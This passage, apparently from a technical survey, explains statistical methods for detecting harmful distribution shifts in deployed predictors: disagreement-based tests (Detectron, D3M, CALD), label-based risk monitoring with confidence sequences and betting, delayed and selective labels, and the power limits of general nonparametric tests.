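The Detectron's definition of harm, introduced earlier, does not mention f's error on Q. Formally, for a loss ℓ and a limit a, the model class must contain a set G of two or more models such that

ℓ(g, P) ≤ a for every g in G, and
Pr_Q[two members of G disagree on x] > Pr_P[two members of G disagree on x].

Any increase in disagreement, however small, satisfies the second condition. The definition also doesn't depend on which of the disagreeing models is right, so the shift still counts as harmful if f is correct on every new input and only the other models are wrong.

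The argument for using f's own class and training algorithm is that they determine how far f generalises. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 degrees. It was about equally accurate at every angle they tried from −5 to 85 degrees, including many absent from its training data. Given enough images, an input-only test would detect a shift from 20 to 30 degrees. But rival models with the same architecture and training should generalise to 30 degrees as the network does, so they should rarely disagree with it.

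### What the theorem and the calibration guarantee

Ginsberg and colleagues prove that enough disagreement implies a shift. Take a rival g that agrees with f on the training data, and count its disagreements with f on n unseen deployed inputs and on n unseen source inputs. If P = Q, the two counts follow the same binomial distribution, so each is equally likely to be the larger, and

Pr(deployed count is larger) = ½ × (1 − Pr(tie)).

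Ties are least likely when g disagrees with f half the time. The probability of a tie is then C(2n, n)/4ⁿ, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. It follows that, without a shift,

Pr(deployed count is larger) ≤ ½ × (1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ).

If P and Q are the same and n = 10, the chance of a tie is at least 0.176, so the probability that the deployed count is larger is at most 0.412. A true probability above 0.412 therefore means that P and Q differ. One comparison cannot establish this, because the deployed count can be larger about 41% of the time by chance alone. Engineers still need a significance test on the two counts.

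A second theorem gives the probability that g's true disagreement rate is higher on Q than on P, starting from a uniform prior on both rates. If g disagrees with f on 1,000 of 10,000 source inputs and on 4 of 20 deployed ones, this probability is about 95%. With so few deployed inputs, though, the prior strongly affects the result. If g disagrees on 2 of the 20, the same rate as on the source inputs, the probability is still about 65%.

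Both theorems apply only to deployed inputs that were not used to train g. With only 20 inputs, setting half aside would leave too few to train g or to count disagreements, so the practical test uses the same batch for both, and neither theorem covers it. Calibration, the resampling of source data described earlier, protects the test against false alarms. It can require training 500 models before deployment, five rivals for each of the 100 calibration batches, although each starts from f's weights and needs little training.

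Calibration controls false alarms when P = Q, but not under a benign shift, because none of the calibration batches has shifted. Ginsberg and colleagues state their null hypothesis more broadly, to include any Q on which f still generalises, and expect disagreement on such a Q to be no higher than on P. The digit experiment makes this plausible for some shifts, but the procedure does not guarantee it.

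### A flaw in the disagreement loss

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the Detectron's loss can train the wrong rival. The rival should maximise its weighted disagreement with f on Q minus its error on P. This quantity is related to the discrepancy distance, but with one of the two models fixed. Counts of disagreements have no useful gradient, so researchers train with smooth losses instead. Such a loss is Bayes consistent if minimising it fully also maximises the original quantity.

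A single input is enough to reveal the problem. Suppose that both the training label and f assign x to class y. Let r be the weight on disagreement multiplied by how many times likelier x is under Q than under P. A rival that changes its answer on x gains r for every unit of source accuracy it loses, so the ideal rival contradicts f whenever r > 1. With the Detectron's losses, the best rival instead minimises

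−log g_y(x) − [r/(N − 1)] × [sum of log g_c(x) over all classes c other than y].

The solution gives class y a probability of 1/(1 + r) and each other class r/[(N − 1)(1 + r)], so another class becomes more probable than y only when r > N − 1. With ten classes, even a perfectly trained rival still agrees with f when r is between 1 and 9, where it should disagree. With two classes, the threshold is r > 1, so this problem does not occur.

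Marchant and colleagues prove that neither the Detectron's loss nor a similar one by Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg is Bayes consistent, and they propose a replacement that is. In almost 80% of the cases they tested, optimizing the new loss gave a larger value of the quantity these losses approximate than optimizing the existing ones. They also report more power for detecting harmful shifts. The flaw in the Detectron's loss weakens the rival models, so the Detectron may miss shifts that a better loss would reveal. It doesn't cause extra false alarms when P = Q, because the calibration batches use the same loss. Consistency is a limited guarantee because it applies to a search over all functions, and comparable results for deep networks remain an open problem.

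### Sampling rivals instead of training them

The Detectron needs the training data and further training every time it tests a batch. Hospitals may not be allowed to keep the data, and a small device may lack the computing power for the training. *Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring* (D3M), which Nguyen and colleagues propose, avoids both requirements by drawing rival models from a probability distribution.

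Engineers train a feature extractor together with a Bayesian last layer, which produces a distribution over the raw class scores for each input. The predictor f makes its predictions from the average of the resulting class probabilities. To calibrate the monitor, they repeatedly draw batches of m held-out source inputs. For each batch, they sample K sets of labels from the model, compute how often each set disagrees with f, and record the highest of the K rates. In deployment, they do the same with each new batch and raise an alarm if its maximum reaches the chosen upper percentile of the recorded values. Calibration and monitoring require only forward passes, so f's predictions never change.

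However, these samples may not be rival models in the same sense. Samples from the last layer alone mostly agree with f, so D3M flattens the class probabilities with a temperature setting and then draws a label at random for each input separately. A set of labels therefore need not match the predictions of any one model, and the disagreement rate depends largely on how uncertain the model is about each input. For example, if the model gives its own answer a probability of 90% on each of 50 inputs, the highest of 100 sampled disagreement rates is typically about 22%. At a probability of 80%, it is about 34%. D3M is therefore close in practice to the confidence tests of the previous section, and probably shares their weakness when a predictor is confidently wrong.

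Nguyen and colleagues report that setting the temperature too high can trigger an alarm on every batch, shifted or not, so they tune it to keep false alarms on source data below the chosen level.

### What the D3M theorems cover

The proofs concern an idealised version of the test for binary classification. It searches every model in the class whose source error is no higher than f's, and compares the largest disagreement with f on P with the largest on Q, as in the toy example at the start of this section. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift deteriorating if at least one of these models disagrees with f more often on Q than on P.

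If the class contains the true rule and the rule has not changed, every rise in f's error is a deteriorating shift in this sense. The true rule makes no errors, so it is one of the equally good models, and its disagreement rate with f equals f's error rate. This is the best theoretical argument for the approach, because it means no harmful covariate shift can leave all the disagreement rates unchanged.

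The converse does not hold, since an equally good model can disagree with f more often without f making more errors. Nguyen and colleagues give a lemma for when the two notions coincide. It requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper bound on the total variation between P and Q, and ε is f's source error. No real shift can meet this condition, because the rise in disagreement is a change in the probability of one set of inputs and so cannot exceed the total variation, which is at most κ. The theorems are therefore about disagreement, and a "non-deteriorating" shift is one in which no equally good model disagrees with f more often.

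For such shifts, the probability of an alarm is at most α, the chosen level, plus a term of order

exp(−n·ε₀² + d),

where n is the number of training examples, d is the VC dimension of the class, and ε₀ is the allowance for the difference between a model's training error and its true error. This guarantee is broader than calibration alone, because it also covers changes in the inputs. But if ε₀ is 1 percentage point, n must exceed 10,000 times d before the extra term becomes small. That is realistic for simple classes and hopeless for large networks.

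The idealised test can also miss a deteriorating shift, because such a shift need not raise the *largest* disagreement. Suppose that, in the toy problem, every input with x1 between 0.5 and 0.6 moves into the band between 0.4 and 0.5. The error of f doubles, because f now disagrees with the true rule, whose threshold is 0.5, on 20% of inputs instead of 10%. But the model with its threshold at 0.6 already disagreed with f on 20% of inputs and still does, so the maximum is unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in such cases the test's power stays close to its false-alarm rate, however many inputs the engineers collect. They recommend training f to a lower error, which leaves fewer equally good models. This can help, but if f's threshold were 0.45, the same shift would still double its error, from 5% to 10%, and leave the largest disagreement at 10%.

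### Tabular foundation models and CALD

Users of some newer predictors have no training run to repeat. The makers of a prior-fitted network (PFN) train it once on millions of artificial prediction tasks. A user then gives it a labelled table and new rows, and it predicts the new rows' labels without updating its weights. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) extends disagreement testing to these models with a method called Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD).

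CALD needs a small, fixed set of labelled source examples, called the anchor set. For each batch, it briefly tunes the decoder (the last part of the network) to predict the anchor labels correctly and to contradict its original predictions on the batch, using the Detectron's disagreement loss. It then records the loss on the anchor set and discards the tuned decoder before the next batch. To calibrate, CALD repeats this with source batches. It raises an alarm if a deployed batch produces an unusually *low* anchor loss.

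The direction of the test may seem surprising. If the new inputs resemble the anchors, changing the model's answers on them also tends to damage its answers on the anchors, so the anchor loss stays high. If the new inputs are very different, the decoder can change those answers without affecting the anchors, and the anchor loss falls. To first order, one step of tuning changes the anchor loss by

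−η × (‖g_a‖² + ⟨g_a, g_e⟩),

where η is the step size, g_a is the gradient of the anchor loss, g_e is the gradient of the disagreement loss, and ⟨g_a, g_e⟩ is their inner product. A negative inner product means that the two goals conflict, which slows the fall in anchor loss. An inner product near zero means that they hardly affect each other.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues show that the inner product is an average over pairs of one anchor and one new input. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two inputs' features multiplied by the similarity of the label changes that would reduce the two losses. On source data, two inputs of the same class tend to have similar features, but reducing the two losses requires opposite label changes. Two inputs of different classes tend to have opposed features, but when there are only two classes, reducing the losses requires moving both inputs towards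 the same label. The product therefore tends to be negative in either case. For inputs far from the source data, the features should be almost unrelated to those of the anchors, which brings the product close to zero.

Their main theorem states that the expected anchor loss is higher for source batches than for shifted ones by at least

T × η × (γ − εB),

minus a smaller correction, where T is the number of tuning steps and γ is the strength of the conflict on source data. Here ε measures how much the features of the new inputs overlap with those of the anchors, and B is a constant. The result is informative only if ε is less than γ/B, which requires a very large shift. None of the ten benchmarks on which the researchers checked this condition satisfied it. They therefore measured the conflict directly, and found it stronger on source data than on shifted data in nine of the ten. The two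 datasets with the weakest or reversed difference also had almost no gap in anchor loss. So the explanation of why CALD works is well supported, even where the theorem does not apply.

The limit on false alarms follows from a simpler argument. If P = Q and the tuning settings are fixed in advance, the deployed batch's loss is equally likely to take any rank among all the anchor losses. With 50 calibration batches and a 5% level, CALD raises an alarm if the deployed loss is among the three lowest of the 51, which happens at most 3/51 of the time, or about 5.9%. This limit doesn't cover the main published comparison, because Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues chose the learning rate using data they knew had shifted. A fixed learning rate avoids this problem, and they report that it gives similar average performance.

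As with the Detectron, the limit does not cover benign shifts. The change in f's error depends only on how much probability moves into or out of the region where f is wrong, which in the toy problem is the band from 0.4 to 0.5, but the anchor loss responds to changes everywhere. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues conclude that no monitor of this kind can raise alarms for all harmful shifts and only those, and they found that large harmless changes triggered alarms.

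### How the verdict depends on the model class

Requiring rivals to match f on source data limits how much disagreement a rich class can produce. For shift A, the discrepancy distance over all straight lines was 0.5, because it allowed comparisons between models nobody would deploy. If rivals must have a source error of at most 10%, the rate at which any function disagrees with f can rise by at most 10 percentage points after shift A. But the result still depends on the choice of class, since the largest disagreement with f differs between classes.

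| Models with source error of at most 10% | No shift | Shift A | Shift B | Shift C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on x1 | 20% | 20% | 29% | 20% |
| All straight lines | 20% | 26% | 29% | 20% |
| All functions | 20% | 30% | 29% | 20% |
| *Actual error of f* | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The predictor is the same in every row. Thresholds on x1 give the right answer for shifts A and B. Using straight lines would raise a false alarm for shift A, because an equally good line can place most of its errors in the lower half of the square, where all the inputs now lie. With the class of all functions, shift A looks slightly worse than shift B. No class helps with shift C.

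A similar explanation applies to the quadratic example of Ginsberg and colleagues, in which linear rivals miss a distant shift, quadratic rivals flag only that shift, and richer rivals also flag a nearby one. Suppose the decision boundary is a polynomial in one feature u, the training data cover u from −1 to 1, and a rival's boundary must stay within 0.05 of f's over that range. A classical result of Chebyshev's gives the maximum distance between the two boundaries outside that range.

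| Degree of the boundary | Largest gap at u = 1.1 | Largest gap at u = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 18 |

If a rival needs a gap of about 0.2 to contradict f on a noticeable share of a batch, straight boundaries never raise an alarm, quadratic boundaries raise one only for the distant batch, and degree-five boundaries raise one for both. A quadratic predictor also belongs to the degree-five class, so the same predictor, giving the same answers, raises an alarm on the nearby batch only if the engineers name the larger class. This limits the Detectron's claim to be model-agnostic.

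Choosing a small class to avoid false alarms is risky because all of its members may share the same mistake. The thresholds on x1 did so in the earlier example, where shift A doubled f's error but left the discrepancy at 0. A rich class makes a shared mistake less likely, but its members can disagree more about harmless changes.

For neural networks, even naming the model class does not determine the test's result, because a rival is limited by how far it can move from f before training stops. The learning rate, the number of training steps, the 5-point accuracy rule and the size of the trainable part all affect this distance. CALD gave different results on several datasets with two tabular models, and Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues suspect this is because one has a much larger decoder. Engineers who use these tests therefore have to choose a training procedure as well as an architecture,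 and another team with the same predictor and data could reasonably choose differently and get a different result.

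## The case for measuring the predictor's errors with labels

If a harmful shift is one that raises the predictor's error, the obvious test is to obtain the true labels of some deployed inputs and count the mistakes. Input-only tests, output-based tests and disagreement tests all measure changes that tend to accompany mistakes, and each can miss a rise in error or raise an alarm when error hasn't risen.

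A monitor that counts mistakes needs only a list of losses, such as 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each correct one, so its result does not depend on the model class. The method works for any loss with fixed limits, not just the error rate. Engineers can give some mistakes more weight than others or, if the predictor outputs a set of possible labels, count how often the set omits the right one. Because the count uses true labels, it rises under shift C, which doesn't change the inputs or outputs.

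### Two bounds and an alarm rule

The source error and the deployment error are both unknown, so engineers have to estimate them from samples. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for the uncertainty in both estimates. Their null hypothesis is that the deployment risk exceeds the source risk by no more than the tolerance ε_tol, and they test it in three steps:

1. Before deployment, compute an upper confidence bound U on the source risk from held-out labelled examples. The true source risk exceeds U with probability at most δ_S.
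2. After each new deployment label, compute a lower confidence bound L_t on the deployment risk from the t labels so far. The probability that L_t is *ever* above the true risk is at most δ_T.
3. Raise an alarm as soon as L_t > U + ε_tol.

Under a benign shift, an alarm can occur only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong, so the probability of any false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. The proof assumes nothing about the type of shift. Engineers can replace the right-hand side of the rule with a fixed limit, such as an error of 20%.

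Comparing the error with a benchmark matters as much as having labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried conformal test martingales, which in their version use labels to check whether the data keep coming from a single distribution. The martingales mostly missed a harmful shift present from the first day, because the shifted data all came from one distribution. They also reacted similarly to slow benign and slow harmful drifts.

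The risk-based rule separated harmful from benign changes in an experiment with handwritten digits. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images, then blurred the images, drew zigzags over them, or moved and distorted the digits slightly. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only moving and distorting the digits consistently triggered an alarm, although this change looks the least serious to a person. They then trained five networks in the same way, and the change was harmful to all of them.

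### Confidence sequences

Step 2 needs a bound that stays valid when it is recomputed as data accumulate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of being wrong at one sample size chosen in advance, and an engineer who recomputes it every day gives it more chances to be wrong. For normally distributed data, a standard test at the 5% level has a false-alarm probability of about 19% if it is repeated on the accumulated data after each of 10 equal batches, and about 37% with 100 batches. With unlimited repetition, a false alarm is certain.

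The engineer could divide the 5% among the tests with a Bonferroni correction. Each test could get half the share of the one before, to leave some for every future test, but the tenth would then have a level of only about 0.005%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried a correction whose shares shrink more slowly, and it still gave much looser bounds than their own method. The correction ignores the fact that successive tests use mostly the same data and tend to be wrong together.

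A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … that all contain the true value θ at once with high probability:

Pr(θ is in C_t for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The engineer can therefore check it after every label and stop at any time. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, quote an explicit formula for normally distributed observations. Rescaled for losses between 0 and 1, it becomes

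average loss ± 0.85 × √[(ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t].

At α = 5%, the margin is 20 percentage points after 100 labels and 6.5 points after 1,000. Both margins are about twice that of a standard 95% interval that also assumes the largest possible variance.

Under shift B, the lower end of this interval would rise above the source error of 10% only after about 415 labels, even if the observed error were exactly 20% throughout. The interval is wider than necessary because the formula allows for the variance of a fair coin, and rare errors vary much less.

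A tighter construction comes from betting. Suppose a gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that f's error is above 10%. Each mistake by f doubles the gambler's money, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 8/9. If the error is exactly 10%, the bet is fair:

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1.

By Ville's inequality, a gambler who makes fair or unfavourable bets, and cannot go into debt, has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20 times the starting stake, so the monitor can raise an alarm when the money reaches that level. If the error is 20%, the money grows by about 11% per label on average, and half of all runs reach the alarm level within about 55 labels. To get a confidence sequence, the monitor repeats the game for every possible error rate and keeps the rates for which the money has not yet reached the alarm level.

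### How many labels shift B takes

Suppose the engineers know that the source error is p₀ = 10% and want to detect the rise to p₁ = 20%. For a single one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, they need approximately

n = [(1.645√(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842√(0.2 × 0.8)) / 0.1]² ≈ 69 labels.

The output-based test needs about 740 unlabelled inputs to detect shift B with the same level and power, because the shift changes f's outputs much less than it changes f's error. The labelled test needs about 20 labels to detect shift C, which raises the error to 30%. Shift A leaves the error at 10%, so the labelled test raises an alarm no more often than its level allows.

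The figure of 69 is optimistic because it assumes one test on one batch, no tolerance and a source error known exactly. Relaxing any of these assumptions increases the number of labels needed. In the simulations of Podkopaev and Ramdas, for example, 1,000 held-out source examples gave an upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the estimated error. With a tolerance of 5 points, an estimated source error of 10% would then give an alarm threshold of 17.5%, only slightly below the 20% error under shift B.

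| The monitor tests whether the error exceeds | Labels for a single test | Labels for continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (source error known, no tolerance) | 69 | about 100 |
| 15% (source error known, 5-point tolerance) | about 340 | about 500 |
| 17.5% (source error estimated, 5-point tolerance) | about 1,480 | about 2,100 |

All the figures are for shift B, with 80% power and a 5% level for the deployment data. The last column assumes that the gambler chooses the best bet for an error of 20%. Continuous monitoring needs nearly 50% more labels, a moderate increase given that it allows a check after every label. Allowing for the tolerance and the uncertainty about the source error requires far more additional labels. With both, the labelled test needs more inputs than the output-based test, but only the labelled test checks whether the rise in error is larger than the engineers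 are willing to accept.

### Shifts that start late

The table also assumes that the shift begins on the first day. When the distribution changes over time, the guarantee of Podkopaev and Ramdas covers the running risk, the average over all inputs since deployment. Suppose f makes 1,000 predictions with an error of 10% before shift B raises the error to 20%. The running average passes 15% only after another 1,000 predictions, even if all of them are labeled.

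*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead uses betting to monitor the current risk. Unlike Podkopaev and Ramdas, Timans and colleagues do not require successive inputs to be independent. But bets made before a shift can also lose money. With the bet above, 100 labels at the normal error rate typically reduce the stake to about 2.5% of its original value, and after shift B it takes about 83 more labels to win that back. Timans and colleagues therefore bet nothing while the predictor's average loss so far is below the limit, and can restrict that average to recent data. They show that the worst-case delay still grows with the time before the shift and shrinks with the size of the violation. In their experiments, comparing a running average with the limit led to many false alarms. The betting method avoided these but had longer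 delays.

Shekhar and Ramdas remove most of the dependence on when the shift starts. They compute the usual forward confidence sequence, which begins with the first observation, and a backward one, which begins with the latest observation and works back. After a change, the forward sequence still reflects mainly the old error, while the early intervals of the backward sequence reflect only the new one. The monitor raises an alarm when an interval from one sequence does not overlap an interval from the other. To detect only harmful shifts, it compares an upper bound from the forward sequence with a lower bound from the backward one, so that a fall in error does not trigger an alarm.

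The method gives up the limit on the probability of any false alarm. It guarantees instead that the average time to a false alarm is at least

1/(2α) − 3/2,

or about 500 labels when α is 0.1%. In return, the average delay has a limit that does not keep growing with the time before the change. Apart from logarithmic terms, the delay is proportional to the variance of the losses divided by Δ², where Δ is the rise in average loss. A rise half as large therefore takes about four times as long to detect. This suits the purpose of monitoring, since the most damaging shifts are found first, but a small rise can last a long time and still cause many errors.

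### Late and selective labels

When labels are delayed, the false-alarm guarantee still holds, but every alarm comes later. For example, a hospital might make 100 predictions a day about whether patients will die within 14 days. Under a shift like B, one day's patients would provide more than the 69 labels needed, but the complete results arrive two weeks later. By then the model has made another 1,400 predictions, with about 140 more errors than usual. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* calls this wait the blind period, when only indirect evidence is available.

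Labels can arrive too late for an alarm to be useful. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a model that predicts whether people will seek mental-health treatment, with an alarm set to go off if precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) fell by more than 5%. With instant labels, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for this outcome, it did not go off within the simulated period. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which used only the inputs, missed the decline because they found no significant change in the three most important features.

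Incomplete labels can also be misleading. In the hospital, a death on the second day is known at once, while survival is confirmed only after 14 days. An engineer who used each label as soon as it arrived would at first see only deaths. Waiting the full 14 days for every patient avoids this bias.

The problem is harder when the predictor's own decisions determine which labels exist. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) shows that such selection invalidates the usual estimate of the error. Suppose engineers see labels for the toy predictor f only where it outputs 1, and the true threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.2. All of f's mistakes then have x1 between 0.2 and 0.4, where f outputs 0, so nobody sees them. The observed error falls from 16.7% to zero, while the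 true error rises from 10% to 20%.

The reliable remedy is to obtain labels for a random sample of all inputs. For a bank, this means granting some loans that its model would reject. Without such a sample, engineers need assumptions about the missing labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying, and uses the outcomes of accepted applicants to bound those chances for rejected ones. If the chance changes by at most 2 percentage points per unit of distance between applicants, and an accepted applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, a rejected applicant 5 units away has a chance between 70% and 90%. For applicants unlike anyone the bank has accepted, the bounds are too wide to be useful. The chance of repaying may also depend on the deployed model, in which case engineers must also allow for differences between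 models.

### Adding labels made by another model

A random sample solves the selection problem but may be small, because experts' time is expensive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* supplements a few true labels with many synthetic ones from a second model. Synthetic labels alone would give a biased estimate of f's error, since the second model also makes mistakes. But the true labels show how large the bias is, so the monitor can correct it:

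estimated risk = η × (synthetic loss on unlabelled inputs) + (true loss on labelled inputs) − η × (synthetic loss on labelled inputs).

Each loss is an average, and η sets how much the estimate relies on the synthetic labels. Suppose η is 1 and the synthetic labels imply an error of 14% on 1,500 unlabelled inputs. On 100 labelled inputs, the synthetic labels imply an error of 15%, but the true error is 20%. The estimate is 14% + 20% − 15% = 19%.

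If the labelled inputs are a random sample, the two synthetic terms cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor or there is concept shift. The false-alarm guarantee of Podkopaev and Ramdas also applies here, as long as η depends only on earlier data.

The second model's quality affects only the speed of detection. If its labels were perfect, one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs would be as informative as 16 true labels. Synthetic losses that were uncorrelated with the true ones would only add noise. The best η is the covariance of the true and synthetic losses divided by the variance of the synthetic loss, with a small correction for the numbers of labelled and unlabelled inputs. The method estimates it from the previous 60 time steps. Whatever the second model's quality, a single step's estimate can now lie anywhere between −η and 1 + η, and allowing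 for this wider range in the confidence sequence slows detection. The method is faster than using labels alone only when the reduction in variance outweighs this effect.

In the experiments, each time step provided one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs. The first test gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images, and the running risk passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for true labels alone. A method that used no deployment labels raised no alarm during the test. In the second test, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its running risk passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for true labels alone.

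The delay therefore fell from about 200 labels to 160 in the first test, and from about 250 to 220 in the second. This reduction is useful, but much smaller than one might expect from 15 extra inputs per label. Better labelling models shortened the delay further. In the language-model test, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest.

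The deployed model can even supply the synthetic labels itself, but not if the loss only records whether a prediction is right or wrong, because the model's predictions would always match its own labels. The researchers instead used a squared loss on the model's class probabilities, and the alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone.

### Predicting the errors

Some teams have no deployment labels. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model on labelled source data to predict the size of f's error on each input. They found that such error estimators were inaccurate but could often still separate large errors from small ones. They therefore flag every input whose predicted error exceeds a chosen threshold and use a confidence sequence to track the share of flagged inputs.

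Some flagged inputs will be false positives, on which f's error is actually small. The method subtracts their share in the source data:

share of large errors in deployment ≥ share flagged in deployment − share of false positives in the source data.

This holds only under the assumption that false positives make up no larger a share of all inputs in deployment than in the source data. In the toy problem, suppose the estimator flags inputs with x1 between 0.35 and 0.45. Half of these are false positives, because f is wrong only above 0.4. If a shift moves 15% of all inputs from above 0.5 into the range between 0.35 and 0.4, f's error stays at 10%. But the flagged share rises from 10% to 25%, so the formula implies an error of at least 20%. The assumption also doesn't help with shift C, which leaves the flagged share unchanged.

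Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on four tabular datasets with artificial shifts. It detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A version that used the average predicted error instead detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. They then trained income classifiers on census data from individual US states and applied them to other states and later years. Only about 2% of the alarms were false, but the method missed about half of the harmful shifts.

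In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) found that the assumption failed for the ordinary error rate when they added increasing noise to images. They propose a weaker assumption, in which missed errors can offset additional false positives, and use the predictor's own uncertainty instead of a second model. Their method is for predictors that keep adapting to new inputs, and the weaker assumption held in nearly all of their tests of these. It failed throughout for a fixed predictor under the heaviest noise. They acknowledge that checking the assumption requires labels from deployment.

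## How much statistical power a general test gives up

The labelled test in the previous section needs only about 69 labels to detect shift B, because it tracks a single number. A test that can detect any change in the inputs has to track many numbers. Each adds noise, so the test needs more data, and how much more depends on how many kinds of change it has to cover.

### Janssen's theorem

A nonparametric test makes no assumption about the form of the distributions it compares. Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that every such test has high power in only a limited number of directions and nearly flat power in all others.

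Roughly, a shift multiplies the probability of each input x by 1 + h(x), and the shape of h is the shift's direction. Under shift A, h is 1 in the lower half of the square and −1 in the upper half. Under shift B, h is 1 in the band between 0.4 and 0.5, and −1/9 elsewhere. Two directions are orthogonal if the product of their functions averages to zero over source inputs, as it does for shifts A and B. For a sample of n inputs, the size of a shift is √n times the root mean square of h. Even the best test for a shift of size 1 has only about 26% power at the 5% level.

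Take any test with level α, any set of orthogonal directions, and shifts of size up to K. In each direction, let the excess power be the largest gap between the test's power and its level. Then

sum of (excess power)² over all the directions ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1).

With α at 5% and K at 1, the right-hand side is 0.082, so no test can have power of 15% or more in more than eight orthogonal directions. There are infinitely many orthogonal directions to cover, and in all but a finite number of them the power is barely above 5%.

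The proof treats the test's result as a random variable that equals 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise, so its variance is α(1 − α) when there is no shift. The excess power in a direction is the covariance between this variable and the factor by which a shift in that direction changes the likelihood of the sample. For orthogonal directions these factors are independent, and each has a variance of at most exp(K²) − 1. Because the test's result has a small variance, it cannot have a large covariance with many of these factors at once.

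The limit holds at every sample size, but the size of a given shift grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so a fixed shift can still become easy to detect with enough data. The theorem is therefore compatible with MMD's guarantee for characteristic kernels. It concerns shifts that are only just detectable with the available data, where the choice of test matters most.

Janssen notes that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is most sensitive to changes in the median. Suppose that x1 stops taking values in every second hundredth of its range, and each remaining hundredth becomes twice as likely. The total variation is 0.5, as in shift A, but the median hardly moves and the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is only 0.01. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level needs about 37,000 inputs in each sample before its threshold falls to that gap, compared with about 15 for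 the gap of 0.5 under shift A. An engineer who knew the pattern could detect it with five inputs, because the chance that five source inputs all fall in the remaining hundredths is 3%.

Choosing a test therefore means choosing which changes it can detect. Janssen advises statisticians to find out which changes their tests detect best, and to pick a test for the changes that matter in the application. The theorem matters this much only if all directions count equally, as Janssen acknowledges. If real shifts come from a much smaller family, a test can concentrate its power on that family and lose little.

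### The price of not knowing the direction

The loss of power is easiest to calculate for Gaussian data. Suppose each input has 1,000 independent features with a standard deviation of 1, and a shift moves the mean in one direction. An engineer who knows the direction can measure the difference between the two sample means along it and divide by its standard error. The result is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean, called the signal here, is zero when there is no shift. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs a signal of 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 for 80% power, or a squared signal of about 6.2.

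An engineer who does not know the direction of the shift can measure the difference along all 1,000 features and sum the squares. Without a shift, this sum follows a chi-square distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 45, so the alarm threshold is about 1,075. A shift raises the mean by the squared signal. A squared signal of 6.2 is much smaller than the standard deviation, so the power is only about 7%. Reaching 80% power takes a squared signal of about 117.

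The squared signal is proportional to the sample size, so the general test needs about 19 times as many inputs. If the mean moves by half a standard deviation, it needs about 930 inputs on each side instead of 50. This multiple grows roughly with the square root of the number of directions. For 10,000 directions, the squared signal has to be about 357, or 58 times the original 6.2.

If the mean moves in a direction orthogonal to the one the aimed test checks, the test's power equals its level, however many inputs the engineer collects. The test picks up only the part of the signal along its own direction, so it loses power as the angle between the two directions grows, but it still beats the general test when that angle is below about 77 degrees. A random guess is usually not close enough, because two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are typically about 88 degrees apart. A compromise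 is to test a short list of plausible directions. If the right one is among ten, the required squared signal is about 16, or 2.6 times the minimum.

Whether a factor of 19 matters depends on how quickly data arrive. A website may collect 930 unlabelled inputs in a second, while a clinic that treats a rare disease may need years to collect that many.

### A million cells

The same trade-off appears in the toy problem. Suppose the engineers know the source distribution exactly. They divide the unit square into equal cells and use a chi-square test to compare the number of deployed inputs in each cell with the number they expect. The table gives the approximate number of inputs needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level.

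| What the test counts | Shift B | Shift A |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in the band from 0.4 to 0.5 | 69 | never detected |
| Inputs in each of 10 bands of x1 | 165 | never detected |
| Inputs in each of 100 squares | 400 | 40 |
| Inputs in each of 10,000 squares | 3,300 | 400 |
| Inputs in each of 1,000,000 squares | 32,000 | 4,000 |

"Never detected" means that the test's power equals its level. Moving from the band to 100 squares requires about six times as many inputs to detect shift B, but it lets the test detect shift A. Finer grids need even more inputs and don't help with either shift, only with changes too fine for the coarser grid.

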